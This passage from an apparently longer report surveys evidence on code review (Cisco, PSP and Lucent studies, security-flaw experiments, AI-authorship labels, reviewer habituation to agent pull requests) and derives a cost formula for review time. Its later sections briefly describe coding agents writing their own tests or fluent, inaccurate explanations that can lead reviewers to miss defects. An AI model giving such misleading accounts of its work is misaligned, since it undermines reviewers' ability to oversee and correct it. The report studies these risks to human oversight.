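| 400 | 4 | 10 | 80% | 25% |
| 800 | 4 | 5 | 80% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 2.5 | 80% | 6% |

The number of defects found per 1,000 lines drops steeply and then levels off. The figures contain no threshold, although on a graph there can appear to be one at 200 or 400 lines.

A drop in defects found per line on larger changes, like the one in Cisco's graph, doesn't show whether reviewers are doing worse, because that depends on how many defects those changes contain. Reviewers may still be finding 80% of the defects if most of the extra lines are harmless edits, such as renamed variables. But if every line is equally likely to be wrong, they are missing almost everything in the largest changes.

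The same problem affects the speed limit. If every review in the table lasted an hour, the first column would also be the review rate, and defects per line would fall as speed rose, again with no change in the number found. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues gave a similar warning in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (1999) about an older study of code inspections that had used size on both sides of its equation.

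Cisco's advice may still be right. A reviewer with only an hour must skim a 1,600-line change, and that very likely does some harm. But the data can't show that the limit should be 200 lines rather than 600.

### How much programmers find in their own code

The detection rate is a better measure than defects per line. It can be estimated from a training course called the Personal Software Process, in which participants write ten small programs and log every defect and when they found it. From the seventh program on, they review their own code before compiling it. Many of the defects they miss turn up when they compile or test the program, so the log shows roughly what share the review caught. This share isn't divided by the number of lines, so it avoids the problem with the Cisco graph.

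*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of records from the course, covering 371 and 246 programs. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in code. Review speed still mattered after the analysis accounted for the programmer's ability.

An earlier analysis of records from the same course, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), found that code reviews faster than 200 lines an hour caught 42% to 44% of defects on average, while slower ones caught 52% to 55%. The ranges cover programs in C and C++, with and without outliers. Both analyses use the same kind of classroom data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

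A difference of about ten percentage points is worth having, but review speed is a poor predictor of how any one review will turn out. Whether a review was faster or slower than 200 lines an hour explained only about 2% of the variation in the share of defects found. Many reviews caught none of the defects and many caught all of them, which can easily happen when a small program contains only one or two.

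Paulk also estimated the effect of time directly, allowing for the programmer's ability, the program's size and the time spent writing it. Each extra hour of review per thousand lines was associated with finding another 2 to 4 percentage points of defects. On a 200-line change, one more hour equals five hours per thousand lines, so it would add 10 to 20 points. This estimate assumes a linear effect, which can't continue indefinitely because no review can find more than 100% of defects. He found no clear review speed at which performance suddenly improved.

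Reviews were also less successful on code that had taken longer to write, by about one point for each extra hour of coding per thousand lines, perhaps because the code was difficult or the programmer was struggling.

There are several reasons not to apply the figure of "more than half" directly to a colleague's or an agent's code:

- The reviewers had written the code themselves. They already knew what it was meant to do, though they might also repeat the misunderstanding that caused a bug.
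- The code had not been compiled. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, note that studies of uncompiled code have found large numbers of syntax errors. A compiler now removes those before anyone else sees the change.
- Defects that nobody ever found are missing from the total. If a review caught five of ten known defects, its score is 50%, but two more undiscovered ones would reduce the true share to 42%.
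- Participants chose their own speed, and careful people may read more slowly.

Paulk also had data from a company, where slower reading showed no advantage. He examined 162 code inspections on a project that maintained a high-reliability system. Inspections faster than the recommended 250 lines an hour found 72% of the defects, and those within the limit found 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. He suggests that the project's many other quality controls made up for hasty inspections. That could explain why few defects reached customers, but not why the fast inspections caught as large a share. Perhaps the inspectors read faster when the code was simple or familiar.

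### What more preparation buys

The Lucent study measured preparation time, the time reviewers spend studying the code alone before they meet. Laitenberger and colleagues collected records of 340 reviews at the company's optical networking centre in Nuremberg, 101 of them of code. The median code review covered 1,450 lines, took 8 person-hours including the meeting, and found 14 defects, major and minor combined. The reviewers were generally experienced, and the researchers regarded them as experts in what they were reviewing.

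The researchers asked whether the number of defects found depended more on the size of the code or on how long people prepared. Larger code might contain more defects to find, and it might also lead people to prepare for longer. To separate these effects, the researchers used path analysis, a set of regressions that distinguishes a variable's direct effect from its effect through another variable.

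In the code reviews, when preparation was one standard deviation higher, the number of defects found was on average 0.56 standard deviations higher for code of the same size (with preparation and defects both on a logarithmic scale). The direct standardised coefficient for size was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Size had a modest link with preparation, at 0.29, so larger code got more preparation, but much less than in proportion to its length.

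The model allowed for diminishing returns by using a power curve:

defects found = a × (preparation effort)^b, with b between 0 and 1

If b were 0.5, for example, each doubling of preparation would increase the number of defects found by 41%. Going from four person-hours to eight would add 41% of the original number, and going from eight to sixteen would add 59%, which is fewer defects per extra hour. The published 0.56 is a standardised coefficient, not the value of b, so a team at another company can't use it to calculate the return on an hour of preparation.

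The results are a good reason to give reviewers time, but they do not prove that more time led reviewers to find more defects. Reviewers who find many defects need more time to write them down, and reviewers may spend longer on code they already suspect is bad. Total preparation time also depends on the number of reviewers, although the link remained when preparation was measured per reviewer.

There is less evidence on fatigue than the common time limits suggest. Laitenberger and colleagues inferred fatigue because preparation levelled off as documents grew, and they knew of no company practice that would explain this. They did not compare how many defects people found in their first and third hours. Fagan based his two-hour limit on experience with inspection meetings. Stopping after an hour or two is easy, since a reviewer can finish the next morning, but the evidence does not support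 treating one hour as a strict limit.

### Adding a second reader

A team can also buy another hour of review by asking someone else. If each reviewer has the same probability p of noticing a defect, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of k reviewers notices it is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 40%, one reviewer finds 40% of defects on average, two find 64%, three find 78% and four find 87%. Each additional reviewer finds fewer new defects than the last because more of the defects they notice have already been found.

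*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports an 18-month experiment with a team building a compiler at Lucent. The researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers and who they were for each of 88 inspections, so it is unlikely that the best reviewers got the easiest code. Teams of two found more defects per line than a single reviewer, but teams of four did no better than teams of two. Two people reviewing separately did about as well as two reviewing together.

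The result for four reviewers is surprising because the reviewers rarely found the same defects, which normally suggests that a third or fourth person would find many more. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams dismissed more of the suspected defects at their meetings, possibly including real ones. There were also only 13 inspections by teams of four and 7 by one person working alone. The researchers stopped the solo inspections early because they were performing badly. This leaves a reasonably good case for a second reader and only a weak one against a third.

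### Average detection rates

Two literature reviews give quite different averages for the share of defects that inspections find. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite one with an average of 57% for code and design documents. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, found a mean of 34% and a median of 30%, with individual results from 8.5% to 92.7%.

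The choice of studies could account for much of the disagreement. Wagner gave every result equal weight, whether it came from one experiment or was already an average, because he often did not know the sample sizes. He also counted any reading of documents to find defects as "inspection". A company's own rate could easily be well above or below both averages.

The 57% is also a poor guide to what one reviewer finds in a modern pull request, because traditional inspections involved a team. By the formula above, two people working independently would each need to find about 34% of defects to reach 57% between them, and four would each need to find about 19%. These figures are only illustrations, since real reviewers differ in skill and some defects are harder to see than others.

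Some of the variation probably comes from differences between types of defect. Wagner cites an experiment by Basili and Selby in which readers found 71% of errors in calculations and 65% of errors in setting initial values, but only 21% of errors in handling data. These percentages could help in deciding what to test more heavily, but the experiment contained only 34 defects, as Mäntylä and Lassenius point out, so finding one or two more could have changed them considerably.

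Porter and colleagues wanted to know what share of the defects in the compiler code reviewers had found, but they did not know how many it contained. They considered estimating the total from the overlap between reviewers' findings, as biologists estimate an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. The method failed because reviewers often found entirely different defects. The remaining option was to follow the code through testing and use, which takes years and still misses defects nobody notices.

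### Defects found per hour

The number of defects found per hour is easier to record, but the published figures vary even more. CM Crossroads gives about 15 defects an hour for Cisco. Wagner found a median of 1.18 per person-hour across published studies, with a range of 0.16 to 6. In the compiler experiment at Lucent, the median inspection found 12 true defects and took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or roughly one defect every two person-hours.

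Differences in counting probably explain at least part of the nearly thirtyfold gap between Cisco's rate and Lucent's. The Lucent figure includes the hours everyone spent in meetings and excludes complaints about style, while Smart Bear's summary doesn't explain what counted as a defect. In the Lucent experiment, only 23% of the issues that led the code's author to change something were true defects. If the same proportion applied at Cisco, its 15 defects an hour would become about 3.5, which is within Wagner's range.

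Even with a strict definition, the number of defects a reviewer finds per hour depends heavily on the code. An excellent reviewer finds no defects in a change that has none. If the rate falls after a team adopts a better coding agent, the team can't tell from the rate alone whether the code has improved or the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

### What reviewers mostly find

Most of what reviewers report has no effect on how the program runs. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 371 from 23 reviews by student teams. Mäntylä sat in on the company's meetings and recorded them, because the company kept no detailed log.

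About 75% of the findings concerned evolvability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change. Typical examples were an uninformative name, a missing comment or a piece of code in the wrong module. About 20% of the company's findings and 13% of the students' concerned behavior that could make the program fail. The others were false alarms.

The compiler experiment at Lucent produced a similar mix. Porter and colleagues found that 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change. Only 13% of the items on the lists that reviewers brought to the meetings were true defects.

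These percentages are shares of review comments, whereas a detection rate is the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. Suppose a change contains four defects. One reviewer writes 20 comments, of which four identify the defects and 16 concern names and layout. Only 20% of the comments are about defects, but the reviewer has found all four. A second reviewer writes two comments, one of which identifies a defect. Half of that reviewer's comments are about defects, but the reviewer has missed three of the four. Bacchelli and Bird's 14% for Microsoft is also a share of comments.

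The mix of findings also depends on what happened before the review. The company's developers had briefly tested their code, and the students had run automated tests on theirs. Testing removes some functional defects but not bad names, so better testing would raise the share of style findings even if reviewers read just as carefully. The students spent an average of 88 minutes preparing to review 188 lines, or about 128 lines an hour, so rushing doesn't explain their low share of functional findings.

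The percentages are more useful for estimating precision. For the Lucent meetings, precision was 78% if anything worth changing counts as a real problem, but 18% if only true defects do. Any comparison between human and AI reviewers needs to use the same definition of a real problem for both.

### Figures for estimating review time

The evidence supports rough ranges. The table lists those that are most useful for planning, with the main reason to doubt each one.

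| Quantity | Range to use | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a careful review | About 200 lines an hour, or slower | Paulk found no clear threshold |
| Share of defects that one careful reviewer finds | 30% to 55% | The low end is Wagner's median for inspections in general, and the high end is from authors reviewing their own uncompiled code |
| Gain from reading slower than 200 lines an hour | About 10 percentage points | It did not appear in the 162 company inspections |
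| True defects found per person-hour | 0.5 to 2 | It depends on how many the code contains |
| Length of one sitting | 1 to 2 hours | Nobody in these studies measured fatigue directly |

The range for one reviewer is a judgement based on different kinds of study, all of which used code written by people. It is not a confidence interval, and individual reviews will often fall outside it. It assumes that the reviewer is competent and reasonably familiar with the code.

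If a 400-line change contains three defects on average, a careful two-hour review finds between 0.9 and 1.65 of them (30% to 55%) and leaves between 1.35 and 2.1. If the defects are spread evenly, the first hour covers half the change and finds 15% to 28% of the total. Anyone using these figures should do the calculation at both ends of the range. If 30% and 55% lead to different decisions about a change, the team can't tell from published research which is right and needs its own data or another kind of check.

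## How unfamiliar and AI-written code affects reviewers

The estimate that one careful reviewer finds 30% to 55% of defects assumes that a person wrote the code and that the reviewer knows it reasonably well. Neither holds when an agent works in a part of the system the reviewer has never seen. In experiments with security flaws, detection fell well below that range when reviewers weren't expecting a particular kind of defect, but rose after a brief instruction. The effect of AI authorship is less clear. Reviewers say they trust AI-written code less, and they look at it longer when it is labeled as AI-written, but few experiments have measured whether they make better decisions about it.

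### Reviewers who are new to the code

Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied review comments at Microsoft in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015). Comments from reviewers who had already edited or reviewed a file were more often useful than comments from newcomers, though newcomers caught up after reviewing the same file a few times. This is a good reason to send changes in one part of a system to the same few people.

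The comparison is weaker evidence about defects. Most useful comments concern readability and structure, so a newcomer could make fewer useful comments and still notice a serious bug. The comparison also omits problems that newcomers don't mention. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a billing job reads a certain table every night won't comment on a change to the table that breaks the job.

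Practitioners see missing project context, such as undocumented constraints and earlier design decisions, as a particular problem with agents' changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 who found them harder, 40.5% mentioned missing context, making it the most common answer, ahead of code that looks right but isn't. Asking the agent may not help, because it may lack that context too.

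### Defects that reviewers do not expect

A reviewer can also be unfamiliar with a kind of defect. Security flaws are a good way to test this because researchers can plant them and count how many people find them. Edmundson and colleagues had 30 developers review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and nobody found all seven.

Two later experiments separate what reviewers know from what they are looking for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, mostly professional developers, a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. The researchers wrote the code for the experiment, so it was new to all the participants.

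Each participant received one of two versions at random. One pasted text from the user straight into a database query, which lets an attacker type in database commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks. The other version let employees buy extra days of holiday but did not reject negative numbers, so anyone who "bought" minus five days would receive money. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, and both are easy to fix. Of the 80 people given the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, but only 14 of the 66 given the negative-number flaw (21%) did.

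Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the difference, since about half of each group found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted in both versions. People who found the bug were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. Years of professional experience did not predict success either, but people who often reviewed code did better, as did those who routinely thought about vulnerabilities when writing code.

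The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. This raised the share of participants who found each vulnerability to 81% and 32%, respectively. No comparison group reread the code without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading alone. Rereading for one kind of fault may also do little to reveal others. Nobody who had missed the ordinary bug reported it the second time, and some participants thought it was the vulnerability.

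A second experiment removed the doubt about rereading by giving separate groups different instructions from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The change contained two flaws. It could write private data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an obsolete method that attackers can break. The table gives the share of each group that found each flaw.

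| Instructions to the reviewer | Private data in the log | Obsolete password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (7 of 33) |
| Look for security problems | 46% (19 of 41) | 61% (25 of 41) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 46% (16 of 35) | 57% (20 of 35) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 46% (19 of 41) | 68% (28 of 41) |

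In Braz and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with security instructions found vulnerabilities 54% of the time, averaged over both flaws, compared with 12% for reviewers without them. That makes them about four and a half times as likely to find one. The paper's figure of eight times is a ratio of odds. The gain of 42 percentage points is far larger than the roughly ten that programmers gained by reading their own code more slowly, although the two experiments differ in almost every other way.

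Adding a checklist did not significantly improve the reviews, even with the short checklist, which the researchers wrote knowing which flaws were in the code. A checklist can remind people to look at password protection, but it may not help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe. Most people who missed the MD5 flaw despite the security instruction said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The only person who found the logging flaw without any security instruction worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about card numbers in logs.

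The usual detection rate of 30% to 55% is too optimistic for planning when nobody has told the reviewer to expect that kind of defect. In these experiments, the detection rate for such defects was 3% to 21%, except for the well-known SQL injection. A specialist who has no time to read an agent's change could still spend five minutes telling the reviewer what tends to go wrong in that part of the system.

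The gain would probably be smaller in daily work than in the experiment. An instruction to look for security problems also leads reviewers to expect one, and reviewers who get the same instruction every day will learn that there usually isn't one. Concentrating on security could also make people miss other defects, which the table doesn't measure.

### What an AI label changes

Researchers can separate the effect of believing that AI wrote the code from the effect of the code's quality by changing only the label. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants.

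Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The difference reached 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage and was negligible on very short ones. Many also said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. However, the length of their eye movements across it, a common measure of how closely people read, stayed about the same.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many of them participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. But the label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some participants looked back and forth between the two. Some of the extra time may have come from comparing the prompt with the code rather than from suspicion of AI.

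Twelve of the 32 also said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI expected few logic errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. One test manager reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare. A label can therefore make some reviewers less careful about logic errors, the defects that matter most.

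Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code written by a model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarizes the study and reports that students who knew a model had written the code searched and verified more, and repaired it better. It also warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that marks code as AI-written if nearly every change in the codebase carries one.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed correction to code under review. Whether the label named a human or an AI as the author made no statistically supported difference. But participants accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex.

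These results can both be right. Tang's students had to work out what the code did in order to repair it, whereas Singh's participants could accept a suggestion with a single action. The second task is closer to approving a pull request, so its results suggest that a team would gain more from making an agent's code simpler than from labelling it, although Singh and colleagues did not test this.

There is less evidence about reviewers' confidence. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. However, they had helped write the code, and a reviewer who hadn't may feel less attached to it.

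### What reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written changes. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
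| Would usually approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if they could not verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Reviewers reported using an average of 2.90 methods to check AI-written changes, compared with 3.03 for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, they asked for clarification less often and ran the code more often. They also more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves before approving. This is hardest for someone new to the code, who can work through every case on the list without knowing that it should include negative holidays.

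*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution. When a change had passed automated checks, respondents were less willing to accept it without further explanation if AI had written it. The gap was widest for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version and 21 were more willing. This caution is reasonable, because it is difficult to tell from a diff whether the code's behavior has stayed the same. But the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about further explanation from a human, so the paper reports the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

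Both surveys record what people say they do. A reviewer who says they would block an uncertain change may still approve one at the end of the working week.

### Fluent code, growing reliance and rare defects

Researchers and practitioners have suggested three reasons why people might miss more defects in agents' code. The first is that the code reads well. Clumsy code can alert a reviewer to a careless author, but a model can write tidy code with sensible names around a serious mistake. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' online discussions, links polished AI code to faster approval, which it attributes to reviewers paying less attention. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.1% of those who found AI changes harder to approve described code that looked right but was wrong.

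These are opinions, and they could be mistaken because people remember the bugs they eventually caught in polished code. The closest experiment, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), examined whether comments in AI-written JavaScript affect how much of it programmers adopt. Adopting code is different from missing a mistake in it. A direct test would put the same defect into polished and clumsy versions of the same code and count how many reviewers found it in each.

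Further evidence suggests that people come to rely on agents, although it has another possible explanation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had done at least ten. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. Comments attached to particular lines fell from an average of 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The size of the changes stayed about the same. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

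Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less. But better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the median wait rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of longer queues than slower reading.

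To counter habituation, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agents' changes. The Microsoft results suggest that this can weaken reviews if it sends changes to people who don't know the files. A team with enough people who know that part of the code can avoid this by rotating only among them. Otherwise, keeping reviewers who know the code seems better, because a newcomer's disadvantage is easier to demonstrate than a regular reviewer's complacency.

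The third reason is that rare things are easy to miss. People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss it more often when targets are rare. The same may be true of code, but none of the code-review experiments described here varied how often defects occurred. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, each participant reviewed one change, which contained planted flaws. A test with realistic defect rates would require many reviews, because most of the changes each person reviewed would be correct.

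Reviewing code also differs from reading an X-ray, because the reviewer has to work out what the program does and not just spot a shape. If reviewers do catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, published experiments overstate the share they catch in a very reliable agent's work. That still wouldn't make a reliable agent more dangerous than a poor one. Suppose an agent gets 200 of 1,000 changes wrong and reviewers catch half, so 100 mistakes get through. If a better agent gets 20 of 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch only 30% because they rarely see a mistake, 14 get through.

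### Smaller changes, tests and explanations

A team should be able to reverse some of the disadvantages of unfamiliar code by making a change smaller, testing it and explaining it. The evidence for smaller changes is mixed. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested with 28 developers whether splitting a mixed change into separate, coherent ones improves review. Reviewers of the split changes raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects. Splitting therefore seems worth doing to save reviewers effort, but it probably won't make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge.

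Showing reviewers the context of a change may help more directly. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues with a tool that analyses what else in a program a change affects. Participants worked faster and found more bugs with the tool. There were only 11 participants, but the tool supplies some of the context that a newcomer lacks.

Tests are most useful to a reviewer who cannot predict what the code will do, but they also draw attention away from the code. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. This is sensible if someone else chose what to test, but not if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

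The developer's original prompt is a safer guide because the agent didn't write it. Fourteen of the 32 people in the eye-tracking experiment used the prompt in their reviews, and seven of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. Checking against the prompt can expose an instruction the agent misread, even when the reviewer knows little about the codebase, but it can't reveal a requirement the developer forgot to mention.

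An agent's own explanation is harder to assess. It can help a newcomer understand why a file changed and where to start reading, but it can also influence what they see in the code. One function in the eye-tracking experiment converted Celsius to kelvin, while the comment above it described a conversion to Fahrenheit. Anyone who compared the two would notice the mismatch. But if an agent writes in a comment that a function handles every kind of refund, only a reviewer who knows all the kinds can check that, and others may take the agent's word for it.

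Records of agents' pull requests don't show how often this happens. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests and found that those with more structured descriptions got faster responses and decisions. They note that the changes in those pull requests may have been easier or better. OpenAI's Codex wrote the most structured descriptions and had the highest share of pull requests merged, at 82.6%. But half of its pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute, which left little time for a description to persuade a reviewer.

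The low defect counts in Cisco's annotated changes are just as ambiguous. Smart Bear attributed them to developers catching their own mistakes, but the notes may instead have caused reviewers to follow the developers' reasoning and miss the same mistakes.

Smart Bear believed that writing notes led programmers at Cisco to find and fix faults in their own code. An agent's explanation can bring the same benefit if the agent rechecks the code while writing the explanation, for example by running the program again and fixing a fault it notices. If the agent only summarises its edits, the reviewer gets a fluent account of what the code was supposed to do but no extra assurance that the code does it. An experiment could separate the benefit of rechecking from the explanation's effect on reviewers by giving them identical faulty changes with and without the explanation. In the meantime, a cautious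 reviewer can read the request first, write down what could go wrong, and look at the code before reading the agent's explanation.

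## Setting the review effort for one change

A review should continue as long as the next hour prevents more loss than it costs. Each hour is usually worth less than the one before, because fewer defects remain. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) builds a general model of testing and review on this idea, and a much simplified version gives a formula for how many hours to spend reading one change. No study found so far tests the formula on agents' code. The formula is mainly useful for seeing whether effort should rise or fall, and roughly by how much, as a task becomes less familiar.

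### From Wagner's model to a formula

Wagner's model adds up the cost of looking for defects, the cost of fixing the ones found and the cost of the ones that escape. It depends mainly on the probability that a given check has missed a given defect after a certain amount of effort. An escaped defect costs money only if it causes a failure in use, because someone then has to repair it and deal with any damage.

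To apply this to one change, suppose that all its defects cost the same and are equally hard to find. Four quantities remain:

- **p** is the average number of defects in changes of this kind when the review starts.
- **L** is the average loss from an escaped defect, minus what it would have cost to fix during the review.
- **c** is the cost of a reviewer-hour.
- **λ** is the speed of detection. After t hours of reading, a share e^(−λt) of the defects is still undiscovered.

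The last line describes a reviewer who is as likely to find a remaining defect in the second hour as in the first. If λ is 0.8, the reviewer finds 55% of the defects in the first hour and 55% of the rest in the second, or 80% altogether. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same curve for people checking AI drafts and traces it to Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy on searching for targets. (Wagner's printed version has an extra factor of λ, which would mean that a review of almost no length had already changed the number of defects.)

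The expected cost of the change is the cost of reading plus the loss from whatever remains:

total cost = ct + pL·e^(−λt)

A little more reading costs c per hour and saves λpL·e^(−λt) per hour. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best review time:

t* = ln(λpL / c) / λ

If λpL is no more than c, even the first minute of reading costs more than it saves, and t* is zero.

At the best stopping point, the surviving share is c/(λpL). Multiplying this by the original expected loss, pL, gives c/λ, which doesn't depend on the number of defects. A team that follows the formula therefore accepts the same expected loss from a risky change as from a safe one, provided both are worth reading. Lijo concludes that a better AI makes the work faster but not cleaner until it is good enough to leave unchecked. This result depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

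### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a 200-line change goes to a reviewer who costs $100 an hour and has a λ of 0.8. At that rate, the reviewer finds 55% of defects in an hour, which is at the top of the range for a careful reader. An escaped defect costs $1,000.

That last figure is at least plausible. In his survey of the literature, Wagner found that repairing a defect in the field took about 27 staff-hours, excluding two extreme values, while repairing one found in a code inspection took a median of about two. At $100 an hour, L would be about $1,000 if 44% of escaped defects caused a failure and those failures did no other damage. Other damage could cost far more than the repair. Wagner found this cost the hardest to estimate, partly because companies seldom publish it.

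| Task | p | λ | Hours of review | Expected loss left | Saving over no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.59 | $125 | $16 |
| Novel | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.96 | $125 | $279 |
| Novel and harder to read | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.19 | $250 | $131 |
| Novel and very hard to read | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.91 | $500 | $9 |

The novel task has three times as many expected defects as the familiar one and needs slightly more than three times the review time. The proportional increase is large because the familiar change was barely worth reviewing. After that, review time rises slowly. Each doubling of p adds 52 minutes, so a change with 1.2 expected defects would need 2.83 hours, only 44% more than one with 0.6. Doubling L, the loss per defect, has the same effect because p and L enter the formula only as a product.

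The result for the familiar change is also more sensitive to the detection rate. If an hour of reading finds 30% of defects, the bottom of the range, instead of 55%, λ is about 0.36. The novel change then needs 2.13 hours, hardly more than before, but the familiar one needs none. A team unsure of its reviewers' detection rate can therefore be fairly confident that the novel change is worth reading, but much less confident that the familiar one is.

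Size works differently from novelty. A familiar 400-line change has twice as many defects as a 200-line change of the same quality, but a reviewer also takes twice as long to cover it, so p doubles and λ halves. The formula then gives 1.18 hours, exactly twice the time for 200 lines. This agrees with Liang (2026), who argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort on AI-assisted work grows in proportion to the size of the task. In Liang's model, effort also rises in proportion to the share of decisions that are new to the agent, but that term is the work of telling the agent what to do, which comes before any review. Liang calls the overall result "essentially bookkeeping" because the model assumes that each decision takes a fixed amount of human effort.

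By the same arithmetic, splitting a 400-line change into two equal halves reduces neither the total reading needed nor the total loss left, unless the reviewer finds the smaller pieces easier to understand. This fits the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, in which reviewers of split changes found no more defects than reviewers of unsplit ones.

### When slower detection means less reading

The last two rows of the table differ only in how fast the reviewer finds defects. When λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, more reading is worthwhile because many defects would otherwise remain. When λ falls again to 0.2, the best review time drops to 55 minutes, because the reviewer finds nothing in most of an hour's reading. For this change, the best review time peaks at 2.21 hours, when the reviewer finds 36% of the defects in an hour. If the reviewer finds less than about 15% in an hour, reading isn't worth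 the money.

A manager who asks for a longer review of a confusing change may therefore gain very little. In the final row, nearly an hour of work reduces the expected cost by $9 and still leaves $500 of expected loss in the codebase. The change remains dangerous because this reviewer can do little to make it safer.

A different reviewer might lower the expected cost. A specialist who charges $200 an hour but has a λ of 0.8 would read for 1.09 hours, for a total expected cost of $469, compared with $591 for the original reviewer. The comparison depends on the ratio c/λ, the hourly rate divided by the speed of detection, so a specialist who finds defects four times as fast is worth up to four times the hourly rate. If no such specialist is available, the team could use another kind of check, leave the riskiest part out of the change, or have the agent redo the work in a form that a person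 can read, such as the Python generators in the Brainfuck experiment.

The team could also write the code by hand. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. It proves that an arbitrarily small difference in the ability to check can change which option is best. For example, suppose writing the novel change by hand would cost $550, including the cost of the author's mistakes. A reviewer with a λ of 0.4 should have the agent write it and then review the result themselves, at a total of $469, while a reviewer with a λ of 0.2 should write it by hand.

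Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's loss from the employer's. In the example, a reviewer who expects to bear only $200 of the $1,000 loss has no reason to read even the novel change, because λpL is then $96, which is less than the $100 at which the reviewer values an hour. A company that wants reviewers to follow the formula has to make sure they use its figure for L, not their own.

*The End of Code Review*, a paper from June 2026, argues that the marginal benefit of human review in general no longer justifies its cost, because agents scan every change and leave fewer defects for people to find. By the condition for not reading at all, with a λ of 0.8 and a $100 hour, this holds only where the expected loss is below $125. That means fewer than one defect in eight changes if each escaped defect costs $1,000, or fewer than one in 800 if each costs $100,000. The argument may well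 be right about a great many small, routine changes. It would be stronger if people were also slow to find the defects that AI reviewers miss, because λ would then fall along with p.

### How far the answer depends on the curve

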